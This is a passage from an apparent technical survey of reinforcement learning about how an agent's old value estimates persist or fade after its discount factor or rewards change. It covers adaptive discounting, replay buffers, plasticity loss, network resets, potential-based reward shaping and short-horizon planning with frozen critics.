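Small changes in γ keep the mismatch small. Each step of the DQN schedule raises the value of a constant reward by only 2%. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, prove a bound for an agent that keeps its values in a table and follows a fixed policy while γ changes slightly between sweeps. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is at most 0.99, the error eventually stays below a million times the largest change in γ per sweep. The bound therefore guarantees values within 1 of the correct ones only if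 γ changes by no more than a millionth per sweep. This is a worst case, but it shows that γ may have to change very slowly when the horizon is long.

### Discount factors that adapt during training

Xu and colleagues adjust γ by gradient descent instead of following a schedule fixed in advance. Their agent updates its network on one batch of experience using the current γ. It then measures how well the updated network does on a second batch, using a fixed reference discount factor, and calculates how a slightly different γ in the first step would have changed that result. It shifts γ in the direction that would have improved the result, then repeats. In 2018 the method set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

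Changing γ during training brings back the problem of outdated values. Xu and colleagues note that a critic trained at γ = 0 may suddenly be a poor fit if γ moves to 1, and that the actor can become outdated in the same way. They give both networks γ as an extra input, so that the networks learn different values and policies for different discount factors. The same weights are still used for every γ, but training at a new γ no longer has to overwrite what was learned at the old one. The networks' outputs are presumably reliable only near discount factors used in training.

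In AdaGamma, a small network assigns each state its own discount factor between 0.900 and 0.999, and the critic has a single set of values. When a state's discount factor changes, training has to adjust the existing values to match, without keeping a copy of the old ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that training such a network to minimise the critic's temporal-difference error fails. The network can reduce the error by lowering the discount factor, because the target then depends less on the uncertain value of the next state. In a simulated navigation task, this produced almost the same discount factor in every state, averaging 0.911. AdaGamma avoids this by choosing discount factors that make one-step targets agree with five-step returns, which it calculates with a separate reference discount factor. In the same task, the average was then 0.971, and the discount factor varied about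 fifteen times as much between states.

An agent trained with AdaGamma scored 6,908 on Humanoid, a simulated walking task, compared with 5,371 for the same algorithm with γ fixed at 0.99. Fixing γ at AdaGamma's average value also did worse than AdaGamma, so the gain did not come only from finding a better fixed γ.

### Keeping a separate value function for each horizon

An agent can avoid overwriting its value function by learning several at once. The method of Samiei and colleagues keeps one Q-table for each discount factor and updates all of them from the same experience. A small gating network uses the state to weight the tables, and the agent chooses its action from the combined Q-values. When the task changes, the gate can shift weight to a table with a different discount factor without erasing any of them. But a change in the rewards still makes every table outdated.

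The tables all evaluate the policy that the agent follows, so the short-horizon table does not hold the values of the best short-horizon policy. Using it can still change the agent's choice. For an agent that always waits in the take-or-wait task, the table for γ = 0.2 gives waiting a value of 0.4 and taking a value of 1. An agent that switched entirely to this table would take the reward at once.

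An agent that uses a weighted mixture of the two tables switches from waiting to taking less easily, because the tables differ in scale. Waiting is worth 7.1 more than taking at γ = 0.9, but only 0.6 less at γ = 0.2. The agent therefore takes only when the short-horizon table has more than 92% of the weight.

Samiei and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of three grid-world tasks with ten random seeds. Returns stayed between 36 and 40, close to those of the best single discount factor for each task. The gate was less reliable at choosing a horizon. In the third task, it settled on one of the better discount factors in four runs but favoured worse ones in five. The agent's exploration and learning rates were also reset at every task switch, so the experiment does not show that the gate could detect and handle a change unaided.

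Keeping separate value functions takes a lot of memory and computation when each one is a large network. In *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026) use a single network that takes the time scale as an input, much as Xu and colleagues do with γ. Their method, GITA, learns from a fixed dataset how to reach given goals. It keeps γ fixed and varies k, the number of real steps that count as one step in the value calculation. Each k has its own bootstrapped targets, so the network learns a distinct value function for each time scale using shared weights.

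This also avoids the change of scale. Every counted step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so values lie between 0 and −1/(1 − γ) whatever k is. But k does affect how clearly the values separate one state from another. For example, by the paper's formula with γ = 0.99, the values of states 1,000 and 990 steps from the goal differ by 0.0005 at k = 1, by 0.37 at k = 10 and by 0.09 at k = 100. Discounting nearly eliminates the difference at k = 1, and the steps are too coarse to show it clearly at k = 100. For nearby goals, a smaller k works best. On a benchmark of navigation and manipulation tasks, GITA's average success rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the strongest method with a fixed k.

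### Lowering γ

There is less evidence on lowering γ, and it is less direct. BBF's γ must fall from 0.997 back to 0.97 at every reset, but the reset also randomises the final layers, which turn the network's features into values. The agent's recovery is therefore weak evidence of how a critic with intact long-horizon values would respond.

Adaptive methods can lower γ as well as raise it while the agent is still learning the task. One of the comparison methods that Wang and colleagues tested reached an average discount factor of 0.900, the lowest allowed, in all three of its environments. On Humanoid it scored 616, against 5,371 with γ fixed at 0.99. In the navigation task, the variant whose average fell to 0.911 lost much less, scoring 26.4, compared with 27.2 with AdaGamma's training objective. The effect of a short horizon on performance evidently depends on the task. Neither comparison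 started with an agent that had already mastered its task at a long horizon, so neither shows how long such an agent would keep acting far-sightedly after γ was lowered. Researchers could test this with the design of the OpenAI Five resumption experiment, training a skilled agent further at a shorter horizon and a copy further at the old one as a control.

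## Where old values survive continued training

The full-sweep calculation applies only when training updates every state and action, each value has its own table entry, and the data match the new objective. Practical agents often don't meet these conditions, and old values can then last indefinitely. A neural network may also learn poorly after long training, even from data that contain everything it needs.

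### Actions the agent no longer tries

Suppose an engineer lowers γ to 0 in the take-or-wait task and changes the immediate rewards to 3 for taking and 2 for waiting. Taking is now the better choice, but the agent inherits the old values of 1 for taking and 8.1 for waiting. It always picks the action with the higher value, so it waits. With η = 0.1, Q(wait) after n updates is 2 + 6.1 × 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 2 and never falls below it. Q(take) stays at 1 because the agent only updates the value of the action it picks. The agent therefore waits forever, even though its objective is fully myopic and its estimate for waiting converges to the correct value.

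As with the two corridors, the agent corrects an overvalued action by trying it, but may never try one that is undervalued. If Q(take) had started at 2.5, which is still too low, Q(wait) would have dropped below it after 24 updates and the agent would have discovered the reward of 3. A greedy agent gets stuck only if the old value of the better action is below the true value of the action it keeps choosing. This is more likely with critics trained on fixed datasets, because many offline algorithms deliberately make them pessimistic about actions missing from the data.

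If no reward is negative and only the discount factor γ is lowered, the correct values cannot rise, so inherited values that were exact under the old γ are never too low. In a deterministic task with values stored in a table, even a purely greedy agent then learns the best behaviour for the lower γ, because it never underestimates a better action before trying it.

Caution learned at a long horizon can persist after the horizon is shortened, whereas the pursuit of delayed rewards tends to correct itself. Suppose "grab" gives a reward of 3 immediately and a penalty of 10 two steps later, while "decline" gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.9, grabbing is worth 3 − 8.1 = −5.1. At γ = 0, it is worth 3, but a greedy agent that inherits the −5.1 continues to decline.

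Random exploration removes the deadlock in small tasks. If the agent with the changed rewards picks a random action 10% of the time, it chooses "take" in 5% of episodes. Q(take) needs seven updates to rise from 1 to above 2, so the agent switches after about 140 episodes. But if the new horizon is longer and the better course requires ten unusual steps in a row, each with a 5% chance, the agent has about a 10⁻¹³ chance of completing it in one attempt.

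Overly optimistic starting values can also hurt learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward of 0 for optimal moves and a negative reward for all others. Agents whose Q-values all started at 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps, because every untried action looked better than anything they had tried. Agents that started at −1 also failed, since the first mediocre action they tried could look like the best one. Agents that started at 0 did well quickly but took a long time to settle, and shifting the starting value by 0.01 solved that problem.

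Müller and Kudenko also discuss a result showing that adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as shifting the starting values. In a task that never ends, raising every reward by 1 at γ = 0.9 raises every correct value by 10. The best policy stays the same, but every value in the inherited table is now 10 too low. Each time the agent takes the action it already prefers, that action's value rises while the others' do not, which entrenches the old policy.

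### Shared weights

When action values share weights, training on some actions can change the old value of an action the agent never tries, but part of the old weights may survive.

The simplest case is a linear critic, Q(s, a) = w · x, where x is a list of features describing the state and action, and w holds one weight per feature. Each gradient update has the form

w ← w + η · δ · x,

where δ is the temporal-difference error. Whatever the size of δ, the update adds a multiple of x. If the data contain the feature vectors x₁ to xₙ, the weights after any number of updates are therefore

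w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

for some numbers c₁ to cₙ. Now let u be a direction at right angles to every feature vector in the data, so that u · xᵢ = 0 for all of them. Then u · w = u · w₀, which means that training never changes the part of the old weights that lies along u. Such a direction exists whenever the data contain fewer independent feature vectors than there are weights. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

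For example, let "take" have the features (1, 0) and "wait" the features (1, 1). The old weights (1, 7.1) give the old values of 1 and 8.1. Suppose the new data contain only "wait", which gives a reward of 2, and γ = 0. Every update changes both weights by the same amount, so training ends with the weights at (−2.05, 4.05).

| Action | Features | Old value | Value after training | Correct new value |
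|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | (1, 1) | 8.1 | 2 | 2 |
| take | (1, 0) | 1 | −2.05 | 3 |
| a third action | (1, −1) | −6.1 | −6.1 | unknown |

The third action's features are orthogonal to those of "wait", so its old value does not change. The estimate for "take" does change, but in the wrong direction, because training lowered a weight that "take" shares with "wait". In this case, sharing weights makes the agent even less likely to try "take", the better action.

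With bootstrapping, the surviving old weights can keep the trained values wrong too. The updates still add only multiples of the sampled features, but the target includes the value of the next state, whose features may point partly along u. The old weights then enter the target at every update. This cannot happen at γ = 0. At higher discount factors, the values may not settle at all. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) cites a well-known counterexample by Baird in which temporal-difference learning diverges even though the critic has more than enough features.

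Weights left over from earlier training are harmless if they don't affect the value estimates of any states the agent can reach. According to *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024), redundant features can allow infinitely many solutions for the weights, but all of them give the same value estimates.

The exact result also depends on plain gradient descent. The optimiser Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which can change the weights along u, and weight decay gradually shrinks all the weights, including the component that the data do not affect.

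In a neural network, the features change during training. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, derive a similar result for the first layer of a two-layer linear network and then test deep image classifiers. Fine-tuning changed the features of images that resembled the new training data more than those of other images. The final layer adapted to the changed features and no longer suited the features that had changed less. On images unlike the new training data, full fine-tuning averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 66% when only the final layer was trained. In deep networks, then, features tend to change less for inputs unlike the new training data, but the outputs for those inputs can still change a great deal because all inputs share the final layer.

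Kumar and colleagues recommend training the final layer first and then the whole network, which in their tests changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that in simulations with small networks, this procedure distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Both works study supervised learning, which involves no bootstrapping and no agent that chooses its own data.

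A critic's starting values can survive in unfamiliar states, while untried actions in familiar states take on new and possibly wrong values. A robotics experiment by Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus, in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, shows both effects. They gave a new agent a trained actor and a critic with random weights, then trained the critic on 50,000 steps of the actor's behaviour. In states from those steps, the critic also gave high values to actions the actor had never taken, so it had generalised from the tried actions to the untried ones. The actor's first updates then led it into unfamiliar states, where the critic's outputs were still close to their random starting range of −1 to 1.

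### Old experience in the replay buffer

A replay buffer can bring old values back even after the critic's weights have lost them. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if nothing leaves the buffer, the newest of k episodes makes up only 1/k of the data. An agent that inherits a million transitions and adds 100,000 still draws 91% of its training samples from the old ones. A fixed-size buffer eventually solves this by discarding its oldest entries.

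The effect of replaying old transitions depends on what changed in the objective. If only the discount factor γ changed, the agent can still learn the correct new values from them, because stored transitions do not depend on γ. The exception is a buffer that stores sums of rewards over several steps, already discounted at the old γ.

If the reward function changes, each old transition in the replay buffer still carries the reward from the old function. The engineer can relabel these transitions by recomputing each reward from the stored state, action and next state. Without relabelling, the critic learns a mixture of the old and new objectives.

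A little old data can preserve the old choice. Suppose the reward for leaving s2 falls from 10 to 1, with γ still at 0.9, so that waiting is worth 0.81 and taking is worth 1. If a fraction p of the stored visits to s2 carry the old reward, a critic trained on the buffer learns the average, V(s2) = 1 + 9p, and values waiting at 0.81 × (1 + 9p). This exceeds 1 as long as p is above 2.6%. If the buffer holds 1,000 old visits, the agent has to make about 37,000 new ones before the critic values taking above waiting. Relabelling the 1,000 old entries with the new reward would remove the problem at once. Replacing the critic with a randomly initialised one would not help, because it would learn the same wrong values from this buffer.

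Replaying old experience can also correct old values that new interaction doesn't update. The agent that keeps declining at γ = 0 must have grabbed at some point to learn that grabbing was worth −5.1. If those transitions are still in the buffer, they record an immediate reward of 3, and replaying them raises Q(grab) from −5.1 to 3 without any new attempts. When only the discount factor has changed, keeping the old buffer therefore helps the agent adapt to the new objective more reliably, because the old data cover actions that it now avoids.

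Wu and colleagues propose sampling old transitions less often, with a probability that falls linearly with age to a fixed minimum. They report that this improves three algorithms on Atari games and simulated robots. They want to keep the network learning, because once it has fitted the existing data, new experience contributes only 1/k of the next gradient, apart from the effect of changes in the bootstrapped targets. For an agent with a new reward function, this method would reduce the share of outdated rewards in training sooner. It would also make the agent replay its few records of abandoned actions less often.

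### Networks that have become hard to retrain

An agent may keep its old behaviour even when the buffer holds good data for the new objective. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe agents' tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They tested an extreme case with Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm for robot control, on a simulated four-legged runner. The agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

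In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a copy with new random weights, and the copy quickly learned to perform near the best possible level. The original agent had collected adequate data, so the problem was in its networks.

That leaves two explanations. The critic's values may be so far from correct that training takes very long to fix them, or the network may have lost its ability to learn new values (loss of plasticity). The actor can also keep producing old behaviour regardless of what the critic has learned.

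Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the first explanation in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They repeated the early-overtraining experiment on a simpler task, with 1,000 transitions and 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. The critic's values rose far above any achievable return, even for actions in the data, where ordinary overfitting would have produced accurate values. With more early updates, the values grew larger and learning started later, but many agents did eventually learn. Others got stuck after their values collapsed and the network's internal features became less varied, which looks more like a lost ability to learn.

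Hussing and colleagues attribute the rise in values to overestimation of untried actions, which the optimiser's momentum then amplified. When they rescaled the critic's features to a fixed length, the values stayed at a reasonable level and the agent began learning immediately after the 100,000 early updates.

Slow recovery alone is weak evidence that a network can no longer learn. The earlier self-loop example uses a table, which cannot lose plasticity, yet with a slowly moving target network its errors take about 14,500 updates to halve. At that rate, an error a million times the size of the correct value would need about 290,000 updates to shrink to the size of that value.

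### Telling old values from a lost ability to learn

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, devised a test that restores a network's ability to learn without changing its values. They freeze the old final layers and add two identical copies of a new random set, one trainable and one frozen. The output becomes

old layers + trainable copy − frozen copy.

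"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection" describes a method that freezes the agent's value network and adds to its output the difference between two copies of a newly initialized network, only one of which is trained. The two copies cancel at first, so every value is the same as before. If performance then improves more than it does in an unaltered agent, the old network had probably lost plasticity, the ability to learn from new data.

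In the Atari game Phoenix, where the agent had stopped improving, the intervention doubled its final score, but in Assault it made no difference. The agent was stuck at about 2,800 points in Assault because it had not tried an action that only begins to matter at that stage of the game, not because of a problem with its network. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied the intervention separately to the actor and the critic in two simulated running tasks, and identified the critic's loss of plasticity as the main cause of slow learning from images.

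In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured both value divergence and plasticity loss in SAC agents. They trained the agents for a million steps on three simulated movement tasks, with random noise added to the observations or actions. They tracked the critic's largest values and tested how well the network could learn small random changes to its own outputs. Plasticity fell most sharply early in training. On the four-legged runner with strong observation noise, the values also diverged and did not recover. On a humanoid walking task, the values did not diverge, but even agents with only mild plasticity loss often failed. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in such noisy settings, keeping the values stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early data.

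Plasticity also depends on how the agent explores. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO, an algorithm that trains on freshly collected experience. They found that the amount of randomness in the policy significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses.

Early training can have a lasting effect on a network even when it fits the new data perfectly. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Igl, Farquhar and colleagues trained image classifiers for 2,500 epochs, or passes through the data. They altered the data during the first 1,000 epochs, gradually reducing the alterations, and used the correct, complete dataset for the remaining 1,500.

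| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final error on training images | Final error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Small but growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

Igl and colleagues suggest that networks reuse old features that are moderately useful, and learn new ones only if the old ones are nearly useless. In a follow-up experiment, early features of middling quality clearly reduced the final accuracy, while almost useless ones did little lasting harm. This is evidence against a general loss of flexibility as the main cause of the harm. The experiment did not test value functions, but it suggests that a critic reused from a closely related task could have more lasting errors in unfamiliar states than one reused from an unrelated task.

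### What resets and other remedies preserve

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues proposed in 2022 to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. With each method at its best settings, resets raised the average score of SPR, an Atari agent, from 0.380 to 0.478 over 26 games. On simulated control tasks, they raised SAC's score from 501 to 656 and that of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly, because the reset layers could learn from the stored experience. Emptying the buffer as well severely hurt performance.

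Resets also helped when values had diverged. In one simulated standing task, an agent's value estimates had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps of ordinary training, while agents with resets learned a nearly optimal policy. Plasticity injection is a poor choice in that situation because it preserves the diverged values. A third method, ITER, from Igl and colleagues, trains a new network to imitate the old one's outputs on current data and then continues with the new network. It improved performance in several games with randomly generated levels.

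| Remedy | Old values immediately afterwards | Source of further learning |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the whole network | gone | new random weights and the old buffer |
| Plasticity injection | unchanged everywhere | new random final layers on top of the old features |
| ITER | roughly unchanged on current data, possibly different elsewhere | a new network with its own features |

Researchers developed these methods for agents whose objective stays the same, so they had no reason to relabel old rewards. If the objective has changed, a critic still values waiting at 8.1 after plasticity injection, and its new layers have to learn a correction of −6.1 to reach the new value of 2. A full reset removes the 8.1 at once, but the new network will also learn from any rewards from the old objective that are still in the buffer.

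## Old values used as shaping rewards or as the value at the end of a short horizon

A frozen critic keeps its values, but further training can overwrite an inherited critic that isn't frozen, and a reset erases it. The two main uses of a frozen critic are to turn its values into extra rewards, or to let the new agent plan a few steps ahead and add the old value of the state where the plan ends. In both cases, the old values may leave the agent's final behaviour unchanged or control it permanently, depending on how far ahead the agent looks and which discount factor multiplies the old values.

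### Potential-based shaping

A shaping reward is an extra reward that an engineer adds to guide learning. If it is badly designed, the agent can learn to collect it instead of doing the task. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids. In 20 runs, the agent received a bonus for every step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. It could therefore earn about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, comparable to the value of reaching the goal, by moving back and forth between two cells, and none of the 20 agents learned the task.

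In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a bonus that avoids this problem. It uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The potential is zero wherever an episode ends. When the agent adds up its discounted bonuses, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels against the −Φ(s) from the next. Only −Φ(s0) remains, whatever path the agent took. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

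An old value function is a natural choice for Φ. In the take-or-wait task at γ = 0.9, the old values are 8.1 for s0, 9 for s1 and 10 for s2. The shaped reward for waiting is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and the two steps after it also earn 0. Taking earns 1 + 0 − 8.1 = −7.1. Waiting is still better by 7.1, as it was without shaping, but the difference now appears in the first reward.

### The same updates as different starting values

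In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the starting Q-values. The proof compares two Q-learning agents. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping rewards. The other starts from Q₀ + Φ, with the potential Φ(s) added to the value of every action in state s, and receives only the ordinary rewards. Both learn from the same transitions in the same order, with the same learning rate.

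Let Δ(s, a) be the total change in an entry since the start. Suppose that Δ has so far been the same in both tables, as it is at the beginning, when every Δ is zero. For the next transition, the temporal-difference error of the shaped agent is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a),

and that of the other agent is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

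Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, it can move outside the maximum, where the discount factor makes it γΦ(s′). The two errors are then identical, so both tables change by the same amount, and by induction this holds for every update.

The tables still differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. An agent whose choices depend only on differences between Q-values therefore chooses actions with the same probabilities using either table. This covers greedy choice, greedy choice with occasional random actions, and the softmax rule, which picks actions with higher values more often. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to other temporal-difference methods.

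For example, let Q₀ be zero and η = 0.1. If both agents try "take" once, the shaped agent's value for it falls from 0 to −0.71, and the other agent's falls from 8.1 to 7.39. For both agents, the value of waiting is now 0.71 higher than the value of "take".

Neither agent had a preference before that first attempt, because a potential built from V raises the values of both actions equally. By contrast, an agent that inherits the old Q-table starts with a value of 8.1 for waiting and 1 for taking. An agent shaped with V has to try an action before the old values can discourage it from repeating that action.

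The equivalence also means that the shaping reward affects what the agent learns only temporarily. Although the potential stays in the reward throughout training, its influence fades like that of any starting value, and the optimal policy stays the same.

Learning can still be slow. Wiewiora points out that when an agent has to find a goal, initial values below the correct ones can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Values that are too high keep the search time polynomial if the environment is deterministic. Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 failed even though their potential was the optimal value function.

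Müller and Kudenko also show that a smooth potential gives some wrong signals. When the potential Φ is positive, a step that raises it by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value earns a negative bonus. At γ = 0.99 and Φ = 50, that threshold is about 0.5. Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can shift these signals without changing the preferences between those states, but it also changes the bonus for ending an episode.

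### Shaping a neural network

Wiewiora's proof is for tables, where an update changes one entry. If an engineer copies an old critic's weights into a new network, an update in one state also changes the inherited values of other states, so copying no longer produces the same learning as shaping. To make the two exactly equivalent, the engineer can freeze the old critic, add its output Φ(s) to that of a new network, and train only the new network on ordinary rewards. The temporal-difference error and the updates to the new network's weights are then the same as with shaping.

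Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe the counterpart for actor-critic methods, a critic that has learned V − Φ instead of V. Its errors on shaped rewards equal the ordinary critic's errors on unshaped ones, so the actor receives the same training signal. The equivalence is exact only if the potential is zero at terminal states, the algorithm bootstraps correctly when it cuts an episode short, and nothing rescales the rewards. Many implementations rescale them, including the one Khabibullaev and Dandekar use in their experiments.

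The experiments used PPO on 9-by-9 grids where the agent saw only the nearest cells. The potentials were distances to the goal, not learned values, but a learned value function in such a task would contain similar information. On a grid with a line of lava and one gap in it, agents learned faster when the potential measured the shortest walkable path. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no clear benefit over no shaping, even though it was also guaranteed not to change the optimal policy.

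The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava during early training. Both potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the rule for terminal states also sets the potential to 0 in lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best ordinary step earned about 0.12. The bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies in lava, so lava is never the best choice, but an untrained agent responds to the immediate reward.

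*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses shaping with SAC and argues that it does little for PPO, because PPO sums rewards over several steps and the intermediate potentials cancel. The potential at the end of the sum remains, however. With Khabibullaev and Dandekar's settings, PPO evaluates an action over about the next 17 steps, so the first estimates with a new critic include the change in potential over roughly that distance. This may explain why the shortest-path potential helped. The effect should disappear as the critic learns V − Φ, as it does for any starting value.

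### A short horizon with the old discount factor

All these guarantees require the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the agent's return. *Length Value Model* (2026), which trains a value function to predict how close a language model's answer is to its end, states this condition. It also recommends keeping the pretrained value function fixed when using it as a potential, because a changing potential makes the reward change during training. According to Müller and Kudenko, the best policy can stay the same when the potential changes, but shaping is then no longer equivalent to using the potential as the agent's starting values.

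Suppose an engineer sets the agent's own discount factor to 0 and uses the old critic, trained with γ = 0.9, for shaping. The agent then maximises only the next shaped reward, and its choice depends on the discount factor inside the shaping term.

| Reward for a one-step learner | Wait | Take | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | 1 | take |
| Shaping term with γ = 0 | −8.1 | −7.1 | take |
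| Shaping term with γ = 0.9 | 0 | −7.1 | wait |

With γ = 0 in the shaping term, the bonus is −Φ(s0) for both actions, so the old values have no effect on the choice. With γ = 0.9, the bonus includes 0.9 times the old value of the next state. The agent then picks the action with the highest r + 0.9 V_old(s′), which is the best action according to the old values.

This agent waits permanently because its reward includes the frozen critic. Updates move Q(wait) towards 0 and Q(take) towards −7.1, so more training strengthens its preference for waiting. An agent with the same one-step objective but a trainable critic stopped preferring to wait after 20 updates at η = 0.1. The objective counts a single reward, but that reward contains the old critic's estimate of everything that follows. A human overseer's approval can contain the same kind of estimate.

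The general case follows from splitting the shaping term. If g is the agent's own discount factor and γ_old is the one in the shaping term, then

γ_old Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_old − g)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping for an agent with discount factor g, so it cannot change the best policy. The rest can change it, because it is a bonus for reaching states with high old values. This bonus is zero when the two discount factors match and largest when g = 0.

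If the old value function was optimal and the task has not changed, the old policy is optimal whatever the agent's own discount factor g is. This is because every action that was best at γ_old has an expected shaped reward of 0, and every other action has a negative one.

The same mismatch can make a far-sighted agent behave short-sightedly. At γ = 0.2, the optimal values are 1 for s0, 2 for s1 and 10 for s2. Suppose an engineer freezes these values, keeps 0.2 in the shaping term and trains a new agent with g = 0.9. With shaping, taking the reward of 1 earns 0, while waiting earns 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6 and nothing afterwards. The new agent therefore takes the reward, although waiting is worth 8.1 in the original rewards at g = 0.9.

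*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) uses a pretrained model's estimates as the reward for further training. The model predicts how many steps a robot still needs to reach its goal, and the reward for each action is the drop in that prediction. This reward is a difference in potential, but it is not added to a task reward. The robot therefore learns to do whatever lowers the prediction, and systematic errors in the predictions become part of the objective.

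### The old value at the end of a plan

Shaping over a limited number of steps is the same as planning with an old value at the end. If an agent adds up only the next k shaped rewards, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀).

The last term is the same for every plan, so the agent maximises k real rewards plus the discounted old value of the state it reaches. If an episode ends before k steps, the old value is zero.

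In the take-or-wait task, this lets us calculate how far ahead an agent must look to detect that its frozen critic is out of date. The old critic was again trained with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10. The entries give the estimated value of waiting, and the agent waits when that value exceeds 1.

| Change since the old training | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
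| Reward at s2 falls to 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| γ falls to 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the reward falls, the agent must look all three steps ahead, because the new reward arrives on the third. If it looks only one or two steps ahead, it keeps waiting however many times it receives the smaller reward, because experience doesn't change the frozen values. When only the discount factor falls, two steps are enough, because the old value of s2 is correct for any γ. The estimate of 1.8 at k = 1 never changes with frozen values, whereas a trainable critic had the same estimate after its first sweep and corrected it on the second.

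In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated truck in highway traffic. The controller chooses speeds and lane changes by planning three steps ahead, and a pretrained DQN estimates the cost of everything after that. The planner also enforces safety limits, which the DQN alone cannot guarantee. The combination had no collisions and the lowest cost of all the configurations compared, including the planner with no final value and the learned policy with no planner.

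Hamze and colleagues note that an optimal value function would make a plan of any length exact, provided the planner and the value function use the same discount factor and no safety limits apply beyond the horizon. They also cite a result by Bertsekas that planning with an approximate value function is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, a procedure for solving equations that converges very quickly near a solution. The planner's choices can therefore be much better than the values it uses.

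A planner relies less on the old value function when it plans further ahead. In a robot-arm experiment in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025), performance came closer to that of an ideal controller as the planning horizon grew, whether the value function was learned by bootstrapping or directly from accurate solutions.

### How long the horizon has to be

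*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) shows how the necessary horizon depends on the error in the old values. Its method, THOR, shapes the reward with a frozen value function and trains a policy to maximise the shaped rewards of the next k steps. A horizon of k = 1 is enough if the value function is exactly optimal, but with errors of size ε the agent can then lose on the order of γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy, because it may repeat the same mistake at every step.

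Their proof constructs a task in which this happens. At each step the agent can move to a good state, which has a cost of 0, or a bad one, which has a cost of 1. The best policy always chooses good states, so the correct total cost under that policy is 0 from a good state and 1 from a bad one. The frozen critic instead assigns a cost slightly above 0.5 to every good state and slightly below 0.5 to every bad one. Each estimate is off by about 0.5, but their order is reversed, so an agent that looks one step ahead always moves to a bad state. Its total discounted cost is γ + γ² + …, which is 9 at γ = 0.9.

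For an agent that optimises over k steps, the upper bound on the loss is 2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). The proof assumes that a single policy is best over the next k steps from every state. Such a policy may not exist, because the best action generally depends on how many of the k steps remain. The bound does hold for an agent that carries out each k-step plan in full before making another.

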